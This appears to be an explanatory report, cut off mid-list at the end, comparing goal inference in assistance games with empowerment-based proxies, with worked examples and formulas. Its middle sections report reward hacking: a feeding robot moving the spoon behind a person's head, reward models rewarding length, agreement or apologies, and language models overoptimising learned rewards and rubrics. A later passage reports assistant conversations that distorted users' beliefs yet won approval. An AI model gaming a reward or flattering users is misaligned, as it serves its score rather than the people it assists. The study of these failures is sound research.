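# When assistants do better by protecting a person's options and control than by inferring their goal

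## What does it mean to help someone without a model of what they want?

An assistant, whether a robot or a program, often has to help a person whose goal it does not know. Designers have tried two broad approaches. The assistant can estimate the goal from the person's behaviour and act on that estimate, or it can skip the estimate and protect something useful for most goals, such as the range of places the person can reach.

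*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person who wants to go through C. One version tries to infer the goal and wrongly settles on B. The other opens whichever doors let the person reach more places, without guessing where they want to go. It opens B and C, so the person can walk through C. Opening A and D as well would add nothing, because the person doesn't fit through A, and D leads to the same place as C.

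The scene is an illustration rather than an experiment, and its setup favors the robot that makes no guess, because opening an extra door has no downside and nothing bad lies behind B. If the robot could hold only one door open, B and C would presumably score about the same, and a guess slightly better than chance would beat a coin toss. The details of the task therefore matter a lot, and describing them requires some terms.

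### The assistance game

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the person is and which doors are open. An action is anything the person or the assistant can do in that state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each of several actions. A reward is a number that scores what happens, with higher numbers for outcomes the person wants more. The principal is the person whose goal the assistant should serve.

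*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) combined these pieces into what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter, θ, that stands for the goal. Only the human sees θ at the start, though both know how probable each value was beforehand. At every step, both observe the state, act, and see what the other did. Because they share the reward, the robot does better by learning θ, and the human does better by revealing it.

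Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot can play optimally without remembering the full history, as long as it tracks the current state and its belief, meaning a probability for each possible θ. That belief may still have to cover many goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in a Minecraft-like world where the goal is a house that only the human can see, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals.

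Reward inference means forming such a belief from behaviour, commands or feedback. It is usually called goal inference when the unknown is a single target, such as a door. The robot uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate goal's previous probability by the probability that someone with that goal would have acted as this person just did, then rescales the results to add up to one. The robot therefore needs a list of candidate goals and a model of how people act on them. An error in either is called a misspecification.

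### The noisily rational human

The standard model of how people act on their goals treats them as noisily rational: they usually pick good options, sometimes pick worse ones, and make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and even switching a robot off all fit this one pattern. In its simplest form, the probability that a person with goal θ makes choice c is

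P(c | θ) = exp(β · r(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′, θ))

where r is the reward of a choice under that goal and the sum runs over every option c′ the person had. Researchers call this the Boltzmann model. The number β sets how closely the person sticks to the best option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the choice approaches perfect maximisation.

Take the doors again. Suppose the robot considers only B and C and thinks them equally likely. The person can step left, toward B, or right, toward C. A step toward the goal is worth 1, a step away is worth 0, and β is 1. Someone who wants B then steps left with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and someone who wants C steps left with probability 0.27. The person steps left. The robot's belief in B becomes

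(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

With β set to 3, the same step would have raised the belief to 0.95. But a person who wants C and steps left to get around a chair gives the robot the same evidence, and a higher β makes it more confident in the wrong door.

Nobody can infer β from a person's choices alone. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a value of β means nothing until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. The model's other known weakness comes from an axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which says that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available. *LESS is More* (2020) describes the result as a duplicates problem. In an example from Pitis, a chooser faces eleven equally good replies, ten of them paraphrases of one another,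 and the model puts about 91% of the probability on the paraphrases. The inference therefore depends partly on how a designer divides up the options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that inferring people's values accurately requires richer models of bounded rationality.

Some doubt about people's goals would remain even if they were perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give a block-building example with two target shapes, X and Y. At one point the only good next move for X is a block at the side, while for Y a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The person places a block at the side. A robot that gave X probability b beforehand now gives it at most 2b/(1 + b), however large β is. If b was 0.2, the probability rises only to a third, and the robot goes on to finish Y. This is goal ambiguity,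 where the evidence fits several goals that call for different help. To resolve it, they propose a robot that expects people to choose moves partly for what those moves signal. In games like this one, such a robot can identify the goal in a single step if the person does choose that way.

### Three families of structural proxy

A structural proxy is an objective computed from what the person being helped can do or reach, with no estimate of their goal. These proxies fall roughly into three families.

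Some assistants protect a person's options. The four-door robot does this by using empowerment as its objective, which measures in bits how much the person's actions can influence future states. Reachability is a simpler, related measure of whether the person can still get to a given state, and how easily.

Others protect reversibility by penalising an assistant for changes that nobody can undo, or that make previously reachable states unreachable. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, observe that the best-known penalties of this kind count what becomes unreachable for the assistant, not for the human. These penalties are structural proxies only to the extent that the assistant and the human lose access to the same states.

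A third family of methods protects the principal's control, meaning the power to direct, correct or stop the assistant. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version on a robot arm in *SAPS*. In their "takeover" mode, the arm follows a pretrained policy until the user moves the controller. The user's command then replaces the policy's movement while the command lasts, without any estimate of what the user intends.

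All of these methods need information about the person or the world. An options measure needs a list of the actions open to the person, a description of states, and a time horizon. In the door scene, the robot must know that this person cannot fit through A, which is a fact about their actions. It must also know that C and D lead to the same place, which depends on how the designer describes states. If the room behind C were ten steps away and the robot looked only five steps ahead, opening C would appear worthless. A reversibility penalty needs a baseline to measure change against, such as what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing. A control rule needs a way to recognise a command and a default for when there is none. In the system of Zhou and colleagues, the default is a policy that follows a language instruction, so the goal enters through that instruction rather than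 through the takeover rule.

A designer who chooses these inputs is deciding which differences between outcomes matter, even without a model of what the person wants. For example, if the state description doesn't include whether a vase is broken, the assistant can't protect the vase.

### Ignorance, uncertainty and models of behaviour

An assistant that is uncertain about the goal can easily look like one that ignores it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. If the robot's average estimate of θ lies between 4/9 and 5/9, its best choice is 50 of each. That choice follows from an estimate of the goal, even though it looks like keeping options open. One more piece of evidence could lead the robot to make only staples. A structural proxy would not change in response to that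 evidence unless the evidence also changed what the person could do.

An assistant can also model how people behave without having a view about what they want. The robot in Heitzig and Potham's theory "neither knows nor forms beliefs about" the actual goals of the humans around it, but it does need a model of what a person would do given each of a wide range of possible goals. It uses this model to compute how likely the person would be to attain each goal, then combines the results into a measure of the person's power. In an assistance game, the assistant uses the same kind of model to infer a person's probable goal from their observed actions. A wrong model of human behaviour may therefore damage a structural proxy, such as the power measure, as well as an inference about goals.

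*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses an objective called effective empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions influence future states, given how they actually behave. Ordinary empowerment measures the most influence they could have. The method's only structural assumption is that the assistant can tell which actions are the person's. It uses the person's behaviour in the calculation but does not infer their rewards. A tool that predicts behaviour does not necessarily use a structural proxy, though. Laidlaw and colleagues complain that autocomplete tools predict what the user will do next when they ought to complement it, and such a tool neither estimates a goal nor protects the user's options.

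### What counts as beating

In this report, one approach is better than another if it helps the principal achieve their own goal more often or more fully. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) defines a formal counterpart, "assistance regret", as the gap between the reward that a human and an assistant collect and the reward that the best pair of policies would have collected in hindsight. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of that best reward over the long run. Falling short of the best reward is therefore only weak evidence that an assistant is bad, and comparing it with another assistant on the same task is more useful.

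Studies should report success, speed, satisfaction and harm separately, because one can improve while another stays the same or gets worse. Zhou and colleagues ran a case study with a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced at controlling robots. On the real arm, assistance cut his task times by 15.5% and left his success rate unchanged, yet he reported a higher workload with it and ranked direct control first. He is one person and had no training with the assisted modes, so the case doesn't show how often these measures diverge. A user study in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) compared several ways for a person and an assistant to control one robot together, an arrangement known as shared autonomy. When the robot had more autonomy, users finished faster but felt less in control. Of the two methods that shared control, they still ranked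 the more autonomous one higher.

User approval is a particularly poor measure of success. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could leave users with distorted beliefs, value judgments that were not their own, or actions at odds with their values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms received more thumbs-up than the baseline. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying the words were not theirs. An assistant can also harm bystanders, people it affects but does not serve, and no measure of the principal's success will detect that harm.

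Du and colleagues directly compared empowerment with goal inference in a simulated grid, where a robot using each method helped the same simulated person past the same kinds of obstacle. Their study with real people did not make this comparison. Participants landed a simulated spacecraft with two automatic copilots, neither of which could see the landing site, and the copilots differed only in whether their training included a bonus based on empowerment. This design can show that the bonus helps, but it provides little evidence about how a copilot with a good explicit model of the pilot's target would have done. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant, which did use inference, outperformed assistants that learned by imitation or by a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. That is good evidence that inference can work with an enormous set of goals, but no evidence about whether protecting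 the builder's options would have worked better or worse.

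## How do learned models of a goal go wrong?

An assistant can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still serve the wrong goal. The true goal may be missing from its list of candidates, or its model of how people act may be poor. The behaviour it sees may fit several goals. A learned score may work on the training data but fail in new situations, including ones the assistant brings about.

### When the right answer is not a candidate

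Suppose the robot that considers only door B, on the left, and door C, on the right, with β at 1, is watching a person who wants neither. The person is watering plants along a wall and takes thirty steps left and twenty steps right. Each step left multiplies the odds of B against C by e (about 0.73/0.27), and each step right divides them by e. The ten extra steps left bring the odds to e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so the robot assigns B a probability of 0.99995.

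Yet B explains the behaviour badly, since someone heading for B should have taken about 37 of the fifty steps to the left. The robot still favours B because C explains the behaviour even worse, and Bayes' rule only compares the candidates on the list. If the robot had also considered "watering plants", with a 60% chance that each step goes left, and had started with all three goals equally likely, that goal would have ended up about seven times as probable as B. More data doesn't help the robot that considers only B and C. After a hundred steps in the same proportions, its odds in favour of B are nearly 500 million to 1. The update doesn't check how well the best candidate fits, though a designer can add such a check.

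A wrong model of the person's behaviour does similar damage, even when the true goal is among those the learner considers. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that inference became far worse when the learner assumed the person was noisily rational but they were short-sighted. Knowing the type of bias often helped a lot, even when the learner misjudged its strength.

Sometimes a learned model of a goal goes wrong because the records are incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people in fields such as healthcare often act on observations that are never recorded. A good decision then looks like a poor one, and the inferred reward is misleading. The paper's method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions appear optimal.

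### How much error can inference tolerate?

No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters a great deal whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) built a formal framework for studying this question. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour over a sequence of steps. They assumed unlimited data and worked out which errors in the behavioural model still let the learner infer a reward whose best policies are the right ones.

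A model that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any error. Even when the Boltzmann model is wrong about how a person chooses, it leads to the right best policies if the person takes the best actions most often and never rules out any action completely. To recover the correct ranking of all policies, the model can be wrong only about β.

Neither model is robust to errors in the discount rate or the dynamics. The discount rate, γ, sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later, and the dynamics describe what each action leads to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that an error in either one, however small, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount rate and nearly correct dynamics would give nearly correct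 rewards.

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and this ambiguity becomes harmful when the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, γ. If we assign each state an arbitrary number Φ and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, the additions cancel over a sequence of moves and the person's behaviour stays the same. A learner with the right γ can therefore safely choose any of these rewards. But if the person's γ is 0.98 and the learner assumes 0.99, an amount of 0.01 × Φ(s′) no longer cancels. If Φ is 1,000 for some state, the learned reward contains a spurious bonus of 10 for entering it, and the observed behaviour gives the learner no reason to reject the bonus.

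This is a worst case. A learner that favours small or simple rewards would be unlikely to pick such a large Φ. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could remove these cases, as long as the true reward is still included.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too proved a bad case. When actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce a very large error in the reward. But their proof has to distort the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They then assumed that the probabilities of actions vary with the reward in a well-behaved way, a condition called strong log-concavity, and proved that

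average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

where θ̃ is the inferred reward parameter and θ* the true one. D is the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the person's actual behaviour and the assumed behaviour. The constant c comes from the log-concavity condition. Halving D halves the bound, so under this condition better human models do bring better guarantees.

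Experiments by Hong and colleagues supported this. Ten people played a version of the game Lunar Lander, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then moved the learner's assumed model of them step by step from near-perfect play toward that policy. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model got closer to the policy.

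Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be close by this measure of distance and still rank policies in opposite orders, and that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward. Hong and colleagues concede that log-concavity fails in a simple navigation problem, and that someone who relied on the bound there could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

The two groups also studied problems of very different size. The experiments had one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, whereas Skalse and Abate allowed any reward function over all states and actions. A single number leaves much less room for a spurious bonus. An assistant that only has to infer where a person is heading may therefore cope with a rough model of the person, if the right place is among the candidates. An assistant that has to learn everything a person values has much less reason for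 confidence.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in larger problems, a reward learned from a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective carries over to new settings about as well as the demonstrator's own. The proof requires that some nearby reward explains the mistaken behaviour, which may not be true if the demonstrator has a strong bias, such as severe short-sightedness.

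### Preferences or irrationality?

If a fixed model of behaviour is so risky, an assistant might try to learn the model and the goal together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot supply both. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, where the planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. Even an assistant that knows π perfectly faces many pairs that produce it. For someone who always walks through door C, these include:

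- a person who wants C and plans well;
- a person who wants nothing, with a planner that produces this behaviour for any reward;
- a person who wants to avoid C and chooses the worst available action every time.

All three predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing the person for longer cannot tell them apart. In this respect the problem is worse than ordinary goal ambiguity, which one more revealing action can often resolve.

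The usual remedy in machine learning is to favour the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs an explanation. The explanation in which the person wants nothing is among the simplest, because it needs little more than a description of their behaviour. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes only a short extra instruction, so the backwards explanation is about as simple as the sensible one.

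They also argue, less formally, that any explanation people would endorse is more complicated, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Getting this wrong could have serious consequences. Whatever policy an assistant follows, at least one reward compatible with the person's behaviour would make the assistant's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

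Designers can start with more assumptions than this, however. Assuming that people usually choose better options over worse ones rules out the person who does everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call for a minimal set of such "normative assumptions". They note that people often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, which suggests that people share some of these assumptions. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) replies that even assuming a person has a utility function is a normative commitment.

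*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) had tried a version of this approach, with a model that inferred preferences together with certain biases and false beliefs. A few actions often fit several sets of preferences, but the model reproduced the range of explanations that human observers gave. An assistant using such a model could at least tell when it was unsure what a person wanted.

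An assistant can learn more about a person's preferences when it can make stronger assumptions about how they choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If the assistant assumes only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero over time, it can learn the best option by predicting that the viewer's last choice was the best one. But no method can guarantee to recover how much better that option is than the rest. If the assistant can also assume that the viewer settles into Boltzmann choices with a known β, it can recover the values of all the options, up to a constant. The assistant needs this stronger result when the viewer's favourite film is unavailable and it has to find the next best one.

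Even if the Boltzmann model is correct, a person's behaviour in one environment doesn't fully determine their reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that the reward is fixed only up to an arbitrary function Φ. This ambiguity does no harm until the environment changes. Observing the same person in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that if those environments vary enough, the learned reward will transfer to new ones, even if it is not fully identified.

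Another option is to ask people which of two outcomes they prefer. Their answers should depend less on how well they plan, which avoids part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The assistant still has to generalise from these comparisons to outcomes that nobody compared.

### Features that merely accompany success

In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always to the right. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) explains that a program trained to collect the coin can therefore learn to run right instead. Both behaviors earn the same reward as long as the coin stays on the right.

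A reward model can contain the same confusion. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons. They used a known true reward to decide which movement in each pair was better. They then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

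| Task | Test comparisons the reward model got right | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training movements approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further back usually also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model relied on the direction from the spoon to the mouth instead of the distance between them. The policy therefore carried the spoon toward the back of the head, and sometimes behind it. High test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test comparisons came from the same kind of movements as the training data.

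The learned reward gave this behaviour an average score of 277 and proper feeding 124, so the policy had succeeded at the wrong task, and weak training was not to blame. In the reaching task, performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles. To do this, a designer must already know which inputs are irrelevant, much as a designer using a structural proxy must know which states to tell apart.

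For language models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists length, formatting and agreement with the user among the features that reward models wrongly favour. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes newer training methods that address the confusion in two ways. RRM adds examples that break the link between a superficial feature and the preferred answer. Crome adds examples in which the qualities that should matter have changed. The 2026 papers still treat the problem as open, but the evidence they cite for particular features is mostly from 2023 and 2024, so it is of little use for judging how large the problem is in the newest reward models.

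### Optimising against a learned reward

Random error in a reward model is a fairly mild problem. Suppose the learned score equals the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean then has an expected true score only 1 point above it. Choosing a higher-scoring answer still gives a better one on average. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error is also harmless because it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. True quality falls only when the errors favour whatever the optimisation selects, as they did with the spoon.

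Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such a fall in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the human and supplied the "gold" score. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from its judgments of pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked both scores. They did this either by choosing the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself. The gold score followed

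best of n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised model, and a and b are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at d = a/b. The small model's own score keeps rising throughout.

Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model acted only like stopping training early, and did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from that model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model.

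An assistant's risk depends on how hard it searches as well as how good its model is. An assistant that uses a learned score to choose between two doors has few errors to exploit, while one that searches thousands of plans for the highest score is much more likely to exploit an error. A fixed structural proxy carries the same risk if an assistant optimises it hard enough, so overoptimisation alone is not a reason to prefer either approach.

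More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The achievable improvement grew roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the original model. By that formula, going from 500 comparisons to 250,000 raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%. The result also suggests that K should grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. Optimising further risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

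Many developers now replace the learned reward model with a written list of criteria, or rubric, which a language model uses to mark each answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found overoptimisation there too. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and had two judges grade its answers to a separate set of questions. One supplied the training reward, and the other was a stronger model from a different family. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but consistent harshness would lower its scores throughout training and would not explain why they fell while the training judge's rose.

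Their remedy leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so no single criterion is a dependable target. Late in training, this raised the average score from the stronger judge by up to 2 points on the medical questions and 7 on the science ones. The science scores still fell 16 to 18 points from their peak.

Other remedies also have limits. Developers can combine several reward models, hoping their errors cancel, but *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes that models with the same pretraining tend to make the same mistakes. Developers can also keep collecting human feedback on the optimised model's new answers and retrain the reward model on it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows overoptimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

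## How can a person's options be measured without knowing their goal?

An assistant that doesn't estimate a person's goal still needs a score to tell useful changes from useless ones. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed measuring how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. This is more useful than counting the available actions, because some, such as pushing on a locked door, have no effect. The three researchers had in mind animals and artificial agents looking after themselves, but research on assistance applies the measure to a person, and the assistant tries to raise that person's score instead of its own.

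### Empowerment as channel capacity

The measure comes from information theory, where a channel is anything that turns an input into an output, possibly with errors. Here the input is what the person does and the output is the state they end up in. Suppose the person starts in state s and takes n actions in a row. Let A stand for the sequence of actions and S for the state afterwards. The mutual information between them is

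I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(S | s) is an observer's uncertainty about the final state before learning what the person did, and H(S | A, s) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is how much information the actions give about the final state.

This amount depends on how often the person chooses each sequence. Klyubin and colleagues therefore take the largest value that any way of choosing could produce:

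E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | s)

where p(a) is the probability of choosing sequence a. This maximum is the channel capacity, and E(s) is the person's empowerment in state s. The p(a) that achieves it is only a tool for computing the score. It doesn't predict the person's behaviour, because empowerment measures what they could do.

The assistant's own behaviour is part of the channel, so a person standing in the same spot has a higher score next to a robot that opens doors than next to one that shuts them. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) account for this by averaging over the robot's possible actions. They also let each of the person's actions respond to what has happened so far, while the 2005 definition fixes the whole sequence in advance. Their version never gives a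 lower score than the 2005 one, and it suits people better because they can correct their course after a slip.

### The doors in bits

In a deterministic world, the same action in the same state always has the same result. Knowing A then removes all uncertainty about S, so H(S | A, s) is zero. H(S | s) is largest when every reachable state is equally likely. In a survey also called *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show that the formula reduces to

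E(s) = log₂ N

where N is the number of distinguishable states the person can reach with n actions.

In the example of the robot with four doors, walking through a door counts as one action, and the person may also stay put. With every door shut, the person can only stay where they are, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Opening B gives them two possible places, or 1 bit. Opening B and C gives them three, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Opening A or D as well adds nothing, since neither leads anywhere new.

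Opening only C would score 1 bit, the same as opening only B. Because the score is logarithmic, each new place adds less than the one before. The first exit adds 1 bit and the second adds 0.58, while going from 99 places to 100 adds about 0.014. An assistant using this score gains far more by freeing someone who is trapped than by giving another option to someone who already has many.

Now add noise. Suppose the person chooses between two rooms, but faulty controls swap the choice 10% of the time. If they pick each room equally often, H(S | s) is 1 bit. Once an observer knows the choice, the remaining uncertainty is

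−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the choice carries about 0.53 bits. Controls that work nine times out of ten are worth only about half as much as perfect ones. If the controls swap the choice half the time, it carries nothing. If they swap it every time, the score returns to a full bit, because the person's choice again determines the room, even though it is always the wrong room.

An equal split between the two rooms gives the maximum here because the errors are symmetrical. In other cases a program has to search for the best p(a), usually with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Suppose one door is open but sticks half the time, leaving the person where they were. The algorithm starts by giving "stay" and "try the door" equal probability. It then computes the KL divergence between each action's results and the average results, which is 0.42 bits for staying and 0.21 bits for trying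 the door. Staying has the more distinctive result, so the algorithm raises its probability and repeats the calculation until the two divergences are equal. The person then tries the door 40% of the time, and the score is 0.32 bits.

### What a person could do and what they actually do

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, use a mountain to distinguish two quantities that researchers sometimes confuse. A hiker at the summit could take any of several trails, so the summit has high potential empowerment, the capacity defined above. Effective empowerment measures the influence the hiker actually uses, such as by taking different trails on different days. An agent that seeks potential empowerment climbs to the summit and stays there.

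*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* applies the effective version to a person and a robot acting together. At each step it takes the mutual information between the person's current action, a, and a later state, s⁺. The delay before s⁺ is random, with short delays more likely than long ones, and a number γ between 0 and 1 sets its average length. At γ = 0.9 the average is about ten steps. The robot's objective adds up these amounts over time:

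E(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here π_H and π_R are the policies that the person and the robot actually follow, and t counts the steps. The formula contains no maximum. Because the formula adds up future steps, the robot can gain by acting now to give the person more influence later.

The score can change a lot when it is calculated from the person's actual behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour. Suppose doors B and C are both open, and the person goes through C 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Their potential empowerment is still 1.58 bits, but their effective empowerment for this choice is 0.47 bits. If they go through C every time, it is zero, because an action that was certain provides no information. Shutting C would leave it at zero, even though the person would have lost the only door they use.

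Effective empowerment therefore works only if the person's behaviour varies. The variation can come from hesitation and mistakes, or from having different goals on different occasions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if someone pursues each goal without randomness, their actions carry no further information about the outcome once the goal is known. A person who wants B on half of all days and C on the other half still produces a full bit of information, even though they walk straight to the correct door every time. Many people with different goals give an assistant plenty of this variation in training, but a single person with fixed habits may give it very little.

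Effective empowerment has the advantage of ignoring options nobody uses. If the person never goes near B, opening it adds nothing to their effective empowerment, while potential empowerment counts B as much as C. Effective empowerment therefore partly reflects what people want, and the paper proves a bound that links it to reward under strong assumptions. But it undervalues options that a person has not discovered or has given up on. If the robot unlocks a door that has always been locked, the score does not change until the person tries it.

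Some researchers also use effective empowerment as a stand-in for potential empowerment because of the data available. An assistant can observe how people behave, but not how they would behave if they used their influence as fully as possible. Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, so it gives a lower bound. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, warn that this bound can be very weak.

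### Three ways to estimate the score

Computing empowerment exactly means considering every sequence of actions. With five possible moves per step, there are 3,125 sequences of five moves and nearly 10 million sequences of ten. Salge and colleagues noted that one of the better approximations for continuous movement had to run offline, which ruled it out for robots. Du and colleagues needed a method fast enough to train alongside a human player, so they used two shortcuts.

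In the grid world, the robot samples 1,000 trajectories from the current state, counts the distinct final arrangements of the person and the movable blocks, and takes the logarithm. This follows the deterministic formula and works well in a small, predictable world. In a larger one, the sample misses places that are hard to reach by chance. If only one particular sequence of ten moves leads to a room, a random sequence will find it about once in 10 million tries. The score also cannot exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however many places there are. Noise can make the score too high, because the count includes accidental outcomes as well as those the person can choose. If the controls swap the person's choice half the time, the method still counts two end states and gives a score of 1 bit, although the true value is zero.

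Counting end states doesn't work when positions are continuous, because almost every trajectory ends somewhere slightly different. For the spacecraft game, Du and colleagues instead simulated 10 random sequences of actions from the current state and used the variance of the lander's final positions as the score.

A formula for a simple case explains why variance can stand in for empowerment. If a person's actions can move something with a variance of up to P, and normally distributed noise adds a variance of N, then empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + P/N). As long as N is small and the same everywhere, a larger total variance means more empowerment. Du and colleagues state both conditions as assumptions. When they checked their method against the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum, it correctly scored the upright position highest. But on an icy slope, where everything slides about whatever the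 person does, the variance would be high and the empowerment low.

Variance also measures how far apart the outcomes are, which is different from how many there are. The table compares the three scores for a person on a line from −10 to 10, assuming random trials reach each place equally often.

| Situation | Empowerment | Score from counting | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person can choose either end | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100 |
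| The person can choose any of 21 evenly spaced points | 4.39 bits | 4.39 bits | 36.7 |
| The person lands at a random end whatever they do | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100 |

Measured by variance, two distant options score higher than 21 options, but no higher than having no control at all. Ten trials are also too few for a precise estimate, since even with normally distributed positions, the typical error in the variance is about 47%. And because the player and the copilot steer the same lander, the score measures how controllable the lander is without separating the player's influence from the copilot's.

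*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* estimates effective empowerment with neural networks. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation. One representation, φ, describes the current state together with the robot's action and the person's action. Another, φ′, leaves out the person's action. The last, ψ, describes a future state. Training goes through these steps:

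1. The person and the robot act together while the program records what happens.
2. The program matches each recorded moment with a state that followed it, and with other states that followed different moments.
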